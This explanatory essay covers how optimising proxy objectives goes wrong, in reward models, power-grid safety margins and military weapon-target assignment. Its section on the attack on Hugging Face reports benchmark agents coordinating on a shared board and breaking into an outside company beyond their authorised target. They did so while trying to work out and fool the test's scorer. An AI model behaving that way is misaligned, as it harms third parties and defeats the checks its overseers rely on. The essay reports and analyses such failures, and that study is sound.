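Under Goldilocks' law, the right amount of optimisation gives a better result than none. To prove it, Marklund and colleagues give the system a starting pattern of behaviour, chosen without information, and make it maximise λ × (expected proxy score) minus a penalty for moving away from that pattern. λ represents optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit, combined with some λ above zero, gives a better result than the contemporary value. The proof requires only that some of the starting plans sometimes turn out better than others.

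A hypothetical system with three actions shows the pattern. The first action does nothing and scores 0 on both the proxy and the true objective. The second is a useful improvement and scores 1 on both. The third is a disaster that scores 2 on the proxy and −1,000 on the true objective. Initially, the system chooses the first two about equally often and the third one time in a million.

| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Average proxy score | Average true score | Chance of disaster |
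|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | about 1 in 26,000 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.70 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 10 | 1.04 | −41 | about 1 in 24 |
| 20 | 2.00 | −999 | almost certain |

At first, extra optimisation pressure mostly moves the system from doing nothing to making the improvement. After that, the system can raise its proxy score little further except by causing the disaster. Between λ = 3 and λ = 10, the average proxy score barely changes, but the average true score collapses.

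Goldilocks' law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and a suitable limit exist. It does not include a method for finding the limit for a proxy the designer already has, and the guaranteed improvement could be very small.

An earlier result showed that a limit of this kind can fail altogether. Developers who train a language model to score well with a reward model usually subtract a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one peculiar answer a score of 1,000. A language model that gives this answer once in every 100 replies raises its average score by 10. If an even more peculiar answer scores a million, the model needs to give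 it only once in 100,000 replies for the same gain, and all its other replies can stay the same. With heavy tails, the penalty for such a small change shrinks towards zero, so the model can get an arbitrarily high score without becoming any more useful.

"Catastrophic" in their title means only that the trained model is no better than the original, which is much milder than the collapse of a grid. They also proved a more hopeful result, that relaxing the penalty can raise quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the answers' true quality. To see which case applied in practice, they examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They thought the errors in real reward models were probably not independent of quality, so the hopeful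 result may not apply directly.

A score with an upper limit prevents this failure, because no answer can earn a million points, but it does not limit the harm. The coding agent's score is capped because a grid cannot have fewer than zero outages, but the agent can still make a huge blackout more likely.

*Take Goodhart Seriously*, published by Maier, Maier and David in October 2025, argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimising a proxy stops helping. Optimising the proxy harder continues to help in what the paper calls the benign regime, stops helping in the weak regime, and makes things worse in the strong regime. The regime seems to depend on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the difference between the proxy and the goal. People cannot write down everything they want as a formula, so they cannot calculate that difference or find out how often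 it is extreme. Maier, Maier and David conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimisation on principle, and they consider the strong regime a plausible default.

Nobody can calculate the breaking point from an unknown goal. But the mathematical results behind the three regimes cover only certain families of distributions, as the paper acknowledges, and calling the strong regime the default is a judgement. An engineer might look for the limit by experiment, raising the pressure gradually and measuring the results. This works if the harm grows steadily but not if it is rare and enormous. In the three-action example, the true score is already falling at λ = 5, yet a tester who ran the system 100 times would have only a 3% chance of seeing the disaster.

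### What the argument assumes

The information theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. But anyone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can infer that a blackout in the next city is bad too. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group are equally good. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching a group, which can be much higher than the chance of reaching any single outcome. They argue that the bound would still be very large, because similar outcomes tend to be either all reachable or all unreachable.

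Whether they are right depends on how broad the groups are. "The lights stay on tomorrow" covers a huge number of records, and a competent operator can nearly always produce one of them. If they formed a single group, 1/p would be close to 1 and the bound would be tiny. But in some of these records the operator ruins its equipment to keep the lights on, so they are not all equally good. A designer would have to split the group to separate those cases, then split it again for each further hidden harm, and the bound would grow each time. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work, so the size of the bound for a realistic objective is unknown.

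The theorem also assumes that which outcomes are attainable is unrelated to how good they are. Engineers try to make this untrue by installing circuit breakers, locks and speed limiters, which make the worst outcomes hard to reach. The assumption is more reasonable for a system that can remove these protections, like the imaginary coding agent, than for one that has to work within them.

A third assumption is that the objective stays fixed. A utility that noticed its thresholds changing could correct the score or switch the agent off. Marklund and colleagues consider continually updating the objective promising, but have not yet established when it would avert a catastrophe.

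The last assumption is that the optimiser understands its surroundings perfectly and always finds the best plan. Developers usually train an AI system on a score, stop early and then deploy it without further changes, so it may not be maximising anything while it is in use. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but they leave open when the trained systems themselves are safe. *Take Goodhart Seriously* points out that limited data, model size and computing time prevent a trained system from satisfying its objective exactly. This mismatch could make a system safer, if it stops short of extreme plans, or more dangerous, if it has learned something other than what its designers meant to teach.

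### A narrow optimiser with dangerous equipment

Most systems that run power stations or assign weapons to targets choose among settings their designers have listed. They are far from superintelligent, and the danger comes from the equipment those settings control.

Cross and colleagues give an example with two trains approaching a junction that has two switches. People most want both trains to go straight on, so that setting has a value of 0.9. Unnecessary turns cause delays, so the value is 0.7 if only the second train turns and 0.4 if only the first does. If both turn, they crash, and the value is 0. Suppose the controller's objective gives the first three settings the same values as people do but gives the crash a value of 1. A controller that maximises this objective will crash the trains, even though the objective is correct for three of the four settings.

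A theorem shows that if people consider no outcome perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrong value can approve an objective that leads to the worst outcome. To rule this out at a junction with 20 switches, the test would have to check every one of more than a million settings. But the theorem shows only that such an objective could pass, and most single errors would do no harm. For example, if the controller valued the second-best setting at 0.75 instead of 0.7, it would still send both trains straight on.

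This controller needs almost no ability, since it only has to pick the largest of four numbers. The trains' weight and speed cause the damage. Setting the switches at random would also be dangerous, causing a crash one time in four. Marklund and colleagues accept that random actions may do great harm in some environments. The claim that catastrophe requires competence therefore holds for a robot that has to learn to stand up, but not for software that already controls powerful equipment.

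A narrow system is easier to protect in other ways, because its designers can often list the most dangerous combinations of settings and forbid them with a constraint. Railways do this with interlockings, which block conflicting routes whatever the controller requests. In the example, the agent controls the interlockings, which removes this protection. The danger from a narrow optimiser depends less on its intelligence than on what its settings can do and whether it can change its own safeguards.

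### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, is a benchmark that scores agents on whether they can break into practice targets. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release. OpenAI and two independent research groups published reports on the attack on 26 August, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

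METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating on a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had described the incident in July as a sign of how aggressively AI agents may pursue their assigned objectives. Zhu, at CSIRO, called it an extreme case of achieving a measurable objective while defeating its purpose, and thought the agents were looking for solutions to the test problems.

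Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports a slightly different motive. The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many of them had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. Within hours the group had found a way to produce the right answer without doing the work. But the agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to fool the check and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. According to METR, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

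Parts of this fit the theory well. The score gave no weight to the security of an outside company, and a random or incompetent system could not have broken in. The agents also found a way to cause harm that their developers had not blocked.

Missing information is a weaker explanation. Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the practice target. They had the relevant information about what people wanted, but it rarely changed what they did, so a more detailed objective might not have helped. One agent refused to take part, and a few others limited their actions on ethical grounds.

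The agents also did not behave like ideal optimisers. They were wrong about how the scorer worked, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, which a system maximising only its own score would not do. METR did not examine how this behaviour arose in training, so we cannot tell from its report whether the fault lay in the objective or in what the agents had learned from it. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

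The incident was serious for Hugging Face because the agents reached private data, but the damage was slight on the scale from baseline to orthogonal value. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

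## How optimising for expected conditions uses up safety margins

A safety margin is spare capacity that lets a system absorb a disturbance without failing. Suppose two parallel power lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). If each carries 50 MW and one fails, its load moves to the other, which can just carry the full 100 MW. A distant power station then offers cheaper electricity than the city's own plants. Raising the flow to 80 MW on each line saves money every hour, but if one line fails, the other has to carry 160 MW and fails too.

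An objective that scores only the forecast day counts the saving from carrying more cheap power but gives no value to idle line capacity. In terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, this safety margin is an omitted attribute, and the optimiser uses it up because cheap power needs the same line capacity. A designer can add disturbances to the objective, each weighted by its probability. This protects well against common disturbances but leaves the system exposed to rare ones, even if every probability is correct.

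### Highly optimised tolerance

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle developed a theory of this trade-off, which they called highly optimised tolerance (HOT), in a series of papers from 1999 onward. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates the theory with an imaginary forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on the grid, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The designer knows where sparks are likely and wants as many trees as possible to survive on average.

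If the designer plants a dense forest at random, most trees join up and a single spark can burn nearly all of them. In an optimised forest, the empty squares form firebreaks, which are close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. On average, trees still cover more than 90% of the grid after the spark has landed. But one misplaced tree in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks start to land evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones, because the largest unbroken patches are where sparks used to be rare.

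Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, reduce the theory to probabilities, losses and resources. In a slightly simplified version of their model, event *i* has probability pᵢ, and the designer gives it an amount of protection rᵢ. The loss if it happens is

lᵢ = rᵢ^(−β),

where β measures how quickly protection reduces the loss. The designer minimises the expected loss, Σ pᵢlᵢ, with the total protection, Σ rᵢ, fixed. In the forest, β is the number of dimensions. Along a single line of trees, doubling the number of firebreaks roughly halves the length that burns, so β = 1.

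A little more protection for event *i* lowers the expected loss at a rate of βpᵢrᵢ^(−(1+β)). At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every event, because otherwise the designer could lower the total by moving protection from an event with a low rate to one with a high rate. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for rᵢ gives

rᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)).

*Some results on a class of functional optimization problems* (2018) gives the same formula for resources spread continuously over an area. Common events get the most protection, and losses are proportional to pᵢ^(−β/(1+β)), so rarer events do more damage when they happen.

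Suppose β = 1, the total protection is 1, and there are two possible events with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The optimal protection against each event is then proportional to the square root of its probability. The table compares this optimum with two other ways of dividing the same total.

| Division of protection (common event / rare event) | Loss from common event | Loss from rare event | Expected loss |
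|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 / 0.091 (optimum) | 1.10 | 10.95 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.25 | 5 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 (even split) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The optimum's expected loss is 40% lower than the even split's, but only because it allows a loss of 10.95 from an event that happens one time in 100.

### Random and chosen disturbances

An adversary who can choose the event will always choose the second one. The optimum then loses 10.95, compared with 2 for the even split. The even split is the best division against this adversary, because any other division gives one of the events less than half the protection and so a loss above 2. The adversary doesn't need to succeed every time, because the even split is better than the optimum once the probability of the second event rises above about 9%.

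A design that is optimal against chance events can be a poor one against an attacker. The original probabilities may have described the past accurately, but they stop being accurate when someone can study the design and act on it. Unlike a storm, which strikes regardless of where the firebreaks are, an attacker has a reason to look for the gaps, because the event with the least protection does the most damage.

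Not every system should protect against all events equally. No adversary can cause an earthquake, and an attacker may lack the means to cause the worst event or the information to identify it. If no attacker appears, the evenly protected system has an average loss of 2 instead of 1.20. The option in the middle row of the table is often more attractive, because it raises the expected loss by only 7% and cuts the loss from the rare event by more than half.

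Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, found a similar trade-off in the forest model when the designer gives large losses extra weight. On a 128-by-128 grid, the average yield falls from 0.904 to 0.900 with a fairly strong aversion to large losses and to 0.888 with a stronger one, while huge fires become much rarer. They warn that the loss of yield could be greater in other models. Robust optimisation and measures of tail risk, which a later section covers, apply the same idea to real systems.

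### How a grid moves towards its limits

Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) argue in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* that economic pressure and repairs together determine how much safety margin a power grid keeps. No single optimiser chooses it. Demand grows by about 2% a year, and operators try to meet it at the lowest cost, so the lines carry heavier loads. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the parts that failed. When the grid has plenty of margin, blackouts and upgrades are rare, so growing demand uses up the margin until blackouts become frequent and lead to more upgrades. These two pressures hold the grid near a critical point, the level of loading at which large cascades suddenly become much more likely.

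A model of 1,000 identical components, each carrying a random load below its limit, shows how abruptly the risk of large cascades can rise with load. The model starts with a small disturbance, and whenever a component fails, all the others take on a little extra load. If the average load is 60% of the limit, each failure causes half a further failure on average, so cascades soon die out. At 80%, each failure causes about one more, and cascades of every size occur. At 90%, each failure initially causes about two more, and the disturbance has an 80% chance of bringing down all 1,000 components.

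*Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems* (Carreras, Lynch and colleagues, 2004) describes a model of the grid's long-term evolution called OPA, after the institutions that built it. The model simulates growing demand, repairs and new generating capacity together. Each simulated disturbance starts with random line failures. The program recalculates the flows and adjusts the power stations, cutting off customers only as a last resort. Any line that reaches its limit may then fail, and the program repeats the calculation until no more lines fail. Demand then rises slightly. If customers lost power, the program also raises the limits of the lines that failed.

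In one run, the average line loading settled at about 70% of the limit, although nobody had set that as a target. When new generation and line upgrades were suitably coordinated, the sizes of the simulated blackouts also followed a power law over part of their range, meaning that the chance of a blackout larger than *x* was proportional to *x*^(−α). If α = 1, a blackout ten times as large is a tenth as likely, whereas under an exponential law the largest blackouts would practically never happen.

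Preventing small failures can make large ones more common in this model. Dobson and his co-workers describe a test in which simulated operators prevented overloads from causing line failures whenever fewer than ten lines were overloaded. Small cascades became rarer, but once the grid had adjusted, large ones were more common than before. They compare this with putting out every small forest fire, which lets brush build up until a fire that escapes control becomes enormous.

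### The fit with recorded blackouts

*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) examined 15 years of North American blackouts. The sizes of the largest blackouts roughly followed a power law, and the record resembled the output of a sandpile model, in which falling grains build up a slope until avalanches of all sizes occur. Self-organised criticality is the tendency of a system to move to its critical point on its own, as the sandpile does. Power laws also appear in records from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China.

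The models match the general shape of the blackout record better than they match how quickly blackouts become less likely as they get larger. In OPA runs on an artificial 382-node grid, a blackout ten times as large was about a quarter as likely. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) uses a longer record, from 1984 to 2006, with corrected sizes for four of the largest western blackouts. It reports that in the western grid, a blackout ten times as large was only about a tenth as likely. A power law fitted the amount of power lost in western blackouts well but did not pass the same test for eastern ones. Carreras and colleagues attribute the eastern result to a shortage of large blackouts in the data.

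Whatever its cause, this pattern matters for any objective that scores expected losses. In the west, blackouts of more than 1,000 MW carry about three to twelve times the total risk of those between 100 and 1,000 MW, depending on how fast costs rise with size. The long-run average size of western blackouts above 100 MW is about 1,500 MW, but in two years out of three the year's average is below 1,000 MW. A planner who estimated expected losses from a typical year would therefore underestimate them and see less reason to pay for margin.

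### Other explanations for the power law

A power law in the record does not prove that economic pressure has moved grids to a critical point. In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen confirmed the power law in the same database, but found that about 30% of blackouts happened in July and August. They also found more long gaps between blackouts than they thought self-organised criticality allowed. Carreras and colleagues replied in 2016 that the gaps depend on the events that trigger blackouts, such as storms, and not on how the grid responds. A slowly changing rate of random triggers fits the gaps well. This answers the objection about timing, but also means the gaps provide no evidence for self-organised criticality. The longer record showed only mild signs in the east that past blackouts influence later ones, and weaker, inconclusive signs in the west.

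HOT can also produce a power law. According to Dobson and colleagues, Stubna and Fowler fitted a HOT model to the North American data by assuming that engineers place barriers to blackouts optimally, and the fit improved when they allowed some misallocation. According to *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), the two theories differ mainly in how they explain very large events. In HOT, these events come from the design's thin protection against rare disturbances, whereas in self-organised criticality an ordinary disturbance can grow into a very large event because the whole system is close to its limit. Carlson and Doyle regard the power law as the least important feature of a HOT system and warn against treating it as proof of criticality. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) shows that power laws can arise in several kinds of network.

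*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) offers a simpler explanation: blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. When failures split a grid into islands, an island containing a very large city may be unable to import enough power, and the shortage is roughly proportional to the city's population. In US data, the two power laws have similar slopes. In simulations of the German grid with lines loaded to at most 90% of their emergency limits, 90% of blackouts involved a single split, whereas we would expect many small steps under the critical-point account. The German network was too small to reproduce the power law, so the simulations only partly support the explanation.

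If Nesti and colleagues are right, extra margin helps less than the critical-point models imply. In their formula, lowering the maximum loading from 90% to 70% would make very large blackouts about 30% rarer if the same lines failed in each cascade. They therefore suggest that local generation and storage, which help customers get through a blackout, may be a better investment than a stronger network.

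All three explanations produce a power law, so the recorded sizes cannot show which one is correct. The case that economic pressure erodes margins rests mainly on the mechanism and on simulations of it. The mechanism is plausible because operators have a reason to use idle lines, but the record does not show how close any particular grid is to a critical point.

### Whether reliability rules restore the margin

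To prevent blackouts, grid operators commonly follow the N-1 rule, which requires that the loss of any single component not cause further failures. In the two-line example, this rule would limit each line to 50 MW, ruling out the 80 MW flows.

*Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages* (Ren, Dobson and Carreras, 2008) tested this reply by adding the rule to OPA and simulating 50,000 disturbances on a standard test grid with 118 nodes. One version of the program strengthened lines only after they had failed in a blackout, while the other strengthened them in advance so that the grid could survive losing any one of the ten most critical lines.

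The rule did restore margin. Average line loading was about 41% lower than with repairs alone, and the grid had about four times as much line capacity for each megawatt it delivered. But the rule mainly reduced the number of small blackouts, and the pattern of larger ones was almost the same. Extending the list from ten lines to fifty barely changed the sizes of blackouts.

Uneven upgrades may explain some of this, because some lines carried only 10% of their limit while others carried 95%. Ren and colleagues also point out that operators often use an upgrade made for reliability to carry more cheap power. Similarly, a wider road relieves congestion until more drivers start to use it.

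The result is a reason for caution, but it comes from a simplified model and does not measure how a real grid behaves. The model strengthens existing lines but never builds new ones, and it leaves out voltage collapse, faulty protection equipment and human error. It also applies each policy on its own, whereas real utilities use both.

The N-1 rule is also better suited to random failures than to deliberate ones. If two lines each fail on one day in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same day only once in a million days, so planning for one failure at a time looks reasonable. But an attacker who can disable one line may be able to disable both at once, and the rule does not guarantee that the grid will survive that.

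## Defence systems that score the engagement and not the war

A military opponent can respond to each decision with one of its own, but the standard formula for assigning weapons to targets leaves this response out. It scores an engagement, meaning a single exchange of fire, by the value of the targets that survive. A decision can therefore get the best possible score and still widen a war.

### The weapon–target assignment problem

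A commander with a limited stock of weapons has to decide how many to fire at each target. Operations researchers call this the weapon–target assignment problem and have worked on it since the 1950s. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the standard version. Vⱼ is the value of target j, Wᵢ is the number of weapons of type i, and qᵢⱼ is the probability that target j survives one weapon of type i. The decision variables, xᵢⱼ, are the numbers of weapons of each type to fire at each target. The commander minimises

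Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ qᵢⱼ^(xᵢⱼ)

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for every i.

The product is the probability that target j survives all the weapons the commander fires at it, so the sum is the expected value of the surviving targets. If the targets are incoming missiles, Vⱼ can stand for the damage missile j would do.

Suppose one missile would do damage worth 10 and another would do damage worth 4. The defender has three interceptors, each with a 50% chance of a hit. Firing two at the larger threat and one at the smaller leaves an expected loss of 10 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.5 = 4.5. Firing all three at the larger threat leaves 5.25, and firing one at the larger and two at the smaller leaves 6. A method called maximum marginal return finds the best division here by assigning interceptors one at a time, each to the threat where it prevents the most damage. On large problems the method is quick but not always exact. Ahuja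 and colleagues found exact answers for problems with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and nearly optimal ones for 200 of each within a few seconds.

The formula has no term for what the opponent does next. A launcher on the opponent's own soil can be listed as a target, with a value and a survival probability, just like a missile in flight. If both numbers are the same for the launcher and the missile, shooting at either one scores the same, even if hitting the launcher could start a war.

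Later versions add terms, but these mostly concern the engagement. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, includes the cost of the weapons and a cap on the chance that a particular target survives. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, spread the calculation across many platforms with limited communication. The four researchers, two of whom work for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, write that modern assignment algorithms help to prevent inadvertent escalation, partly by making fire more precise and reducing collateral damage. This is plausible, since a country that has lost little may feel less pressure to retaliate. But their objective is the surviving value of the targets plus the cost of the weapons, so the algorithm would choose a more provocative option over a calmer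 one if it scored slightly better.

A model can also cover several rounds of fire without including the attacker's response. In *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the defender fires, sees which threats are left and fires again. The paper compares three objectives: clearing all the threats as fast as possible, maximising the chance of clearing them by a deadline, and making the most useful shots before the deadline. Under all three, the set of threats can only shrink, and the defender must use its full firing capacity in every round. A real attacker who noticed that the defender always fired at full capacity could send cheap drones first to draw the interceptors, then send the missiles.

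Researchers know how to model an opponent who adapts. Mammadov and colleagues mention a "surface-to-air missile defense game" used to choose where to put missile batteries based on the attacker's expected strategy. However, it is much harder to predict whether a government will widen a war than which base an attacker will choose.

Designers are also under pressure to narrow the objective because interceptors leave little time for calculation. According to *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), assigning interceptors to targets and planning their flight paths together is too slow for real-time use at realistic scales. Practical systems instead score each pairing of interceptor and target using their current motion and a few mission parameters.

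### The fixed-opponent error

Let x be the commander's decision, y the opponent's behaviour and f(x, y) how well things go for the commander's side. A system that treats the opponent as fixed solves

max f(x, y₀),

where y₀ is what the opponent is doing now or has done before. But the opponent reacts to x, so the world returns f(x, y(x)).

If x can vary continuously, the system settles where ∂f/∂x = 0. The full effect of a small change in x is

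∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y) × (dy/dx).

The extra term is how much the opponent's behaviour changes, multiplied by how much that change matters. A system that leaves it out finds the right answer only if the opponent doesn't react or the reaction makes no difference.

Better intelligence about y₀ does not remove the error, because the opponent's past behaviour was a response to past decisions. Frequent replanning doesn't remove it either, because a system that updates y₀ after every exchange accounts for the opponent's latest move but not for the response its own next move will provoke. If two such systems each respond to an attack with one that is 20% larger, the tenth response is about six times as large as the first attack.

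The basic weapon–target formula has no variable for the opponent's later behaviour. It therefore ranks options as if a wider war were equally likely whatever the commander fires at, or as if such a war would do no harm.

In many engagements the omission is harmless. A ship's crew under missile attack has to shoot the missiles down, and doing so is unlikely to give the attacker a new grievance. The omission becomes dangerous when the system can choose an option that would change the opponent's behaviour, such as a strike on enemy launchers.

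### An interceptor and a launcher

In a hypothetical missile attack, a defence system has two options. Option A, intercepting the missiles, has an expected loss of 10 in the engagement and a 1% chance of leading to a wider war. Option B, intercepting the missiles and also striking the launchers, has an expected loss of 4 in the engagement and a 5% chance of a wider war.

Option B scores better when the objective covers only the engagement, because 4 is less than 10. To cover the war as well, the objective must add the loss from a war multiplied by the probability of that war.

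| Cost of a wider war | Total for A (intercept only) | Total for B (also strike launchers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 11 | 9 |
| 150 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 54 |

Option B stops being the better choice once the loss from a wider war exceeds 150. That threshold is the loss B prevents in the engagement (6) divided by the risk it adds of a wider war (0.04).

The result depends heavily on the probabilities. If option B's risk were 1.5% instead of 5%, the break-even cost would be 1,200, and option B would be slightly better at a cost of 1,000. If destroying the launchers made a wider war less likely, because the opponent could no longer fight one, option B would be better whatever the cost of a wider war. Supporters of pre-emptive strikes often make this argument, and it is sometimes right.

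Nobody can estimate these probabilities well. There have been few comparable crises, and they involved different leaders and weapons. Suppose commanders had chosen option B in 20 very similar crises and none had led to a wider war. The chance of this record would be 36% if the risk were 5% per crisis and 82% if it were 1%, so it would only weakly favour the lower figure. The opponent also has reasons to hide how it would respond, and its leaders may not know themselves until the crisis happens. Simulated crises, including those with language models that the next section covers, can provide more cases, but they don't involve the real leaders.

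The harm a wider war would do is just as uncertain, because there is no agreed unit for adding up deaths, a ruined economy and a lost alliance. A remote possibility can also dominate the estimate. If one wider war in 100 turned nuclear, and that added a million units of harm, the average harm per wider war would rise by 10,000 units.

But leaving the war out amounts to estimating it at zero, as it did with the delivery planner's crash risk. The break-even figure is easier to work with than a full estimate. If option B really adds four percentage points of risk, the commander only has to judge whether a wider war would be more than 15 times as bad as the expected loss under option A. Most commanders could answer that quickly, but they would find it much harder to say whether the added risk was four percentage points or half of one.

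### Body counts in Vietnam

The Vietnam War is the clearest real case of a bad military objective, although people and not software did the optimising. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces there from 1964 to 1968, pursued a strategy of attrition, hoping to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them. The war had no stable front line to measure progress by, so the command relied heavily on the number of enemy dead.

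The data were poor largely because of the objective. Officers whose careers depended on high body counts had a reason to inflate them, and some units counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers. Most of the US Army generals who answered a later survey by Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, said that units often inflated the figures.

The strategy would have failed even with accurate body counts, because it assumed that the enemy's willingness to fight was fixed. Pentagon analysts found during the war that the enemy started most of the firefights. North Vietnam and the Viet Cong could fight less when their losses were high and more when they had replacements, so US commanders could not reach the crossover point just by fighting harder.

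### False alarms in 1983 and 2003

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, broke protocol by refusing to report the alert as a confirmed attack. According to Arab News, he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

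The fault was in Oko's data. Its objective, to detect launches, was reasonable, and it did not choose a response. Arab News credits Petrov with preventing a retaliatory nuclear strike, but Soviet leaders would still have had to order one. Petrov thought that nobody above him would have contradicted the warning if he had passed it on.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal also failed to reach the battery. A British board of inquiry found, among other things, that the classification rules were too broad. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that had taught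 crews to trust its software.

The main faults were therefore in the data and in the way people worked with the machine. Better weapon assignment would not have helped, because the weapon–target formula takes its list of targets as given. Still, the decision to fire should account for the harm a mistaken shot would do. Iraq launched few ballistic missiles during the invasion, while coalition aircraft made tens of thousands of flights, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to endanger some friendly crews. The US military responded by tightening the rules for firing and working on identification and training.

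### Target production in Gaza

Arab News lists several machine-learning systems that Israeli forces have reportedly used in Gaza, including Habsora ("the Gospel") and Lavender. The systems search surveillance feeds, communications data and existing databases, then propose targets, munitions and strike schedules. Analysts who had produced about 50 targets a year reportedly went on to produce as many as 100 a day, which would be about 730 times as many if sustained for a year.

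The number of targets is an easy proxy for military progress, but like the body count, it rises as much with a doubtful target as with a good one. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that people often made only cursory checks of Lavender's suggestions. The Israeli military replied in 2024 that such systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and military orders.

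The public record does not include these systems' formulas, so it cannot show that an objective function was at fault. If the reports are accurate, the fault lay mainly with the command, which decided how much checking each suggestion needed. If commanders also judged units by how many targets they produced, the wider organisation's objective was at fault too, even if the software's score was sound.

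### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. US planners had listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force.

The clearest fault was an outdated entry in the targeting database. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but satellite images show that a wall separated it from the compound by 2017. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, using a tool that had no link to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times in later years, but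 nobody corrected the entry.

The command made this old mistake harder to catch. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026) that the order was for an overwhelming assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and left little time to finalise the target list. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the site, though it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

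A further problem was that some staff expected the targeting software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, officials told the Los Angeles Times. Central Command relied on Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 kinds of data and cut some of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the platform uses Anthropic's Claude model to help rank targets by strategic importance. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, which has reportedly caught some anomalies.

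In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials said that people had made the error. They said the compound was probably on a target list that the military had built up over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. They added that AI might even have prevented the strike, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Their account fits the evidence on the original mistake, but it doesn't show whether staff would have checked the site more carefully if they had relied less on the software.

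A better objective function would probably not have saved the school, because even a very large penalty for killing civilians would have had no effect if the database recorded none at the site. But an objective that rewards volume and speed can make data errors more dangerous, because checking an old entry takes time and adds no targets. The campaign moved too fast to leave time for review as a safety margin.

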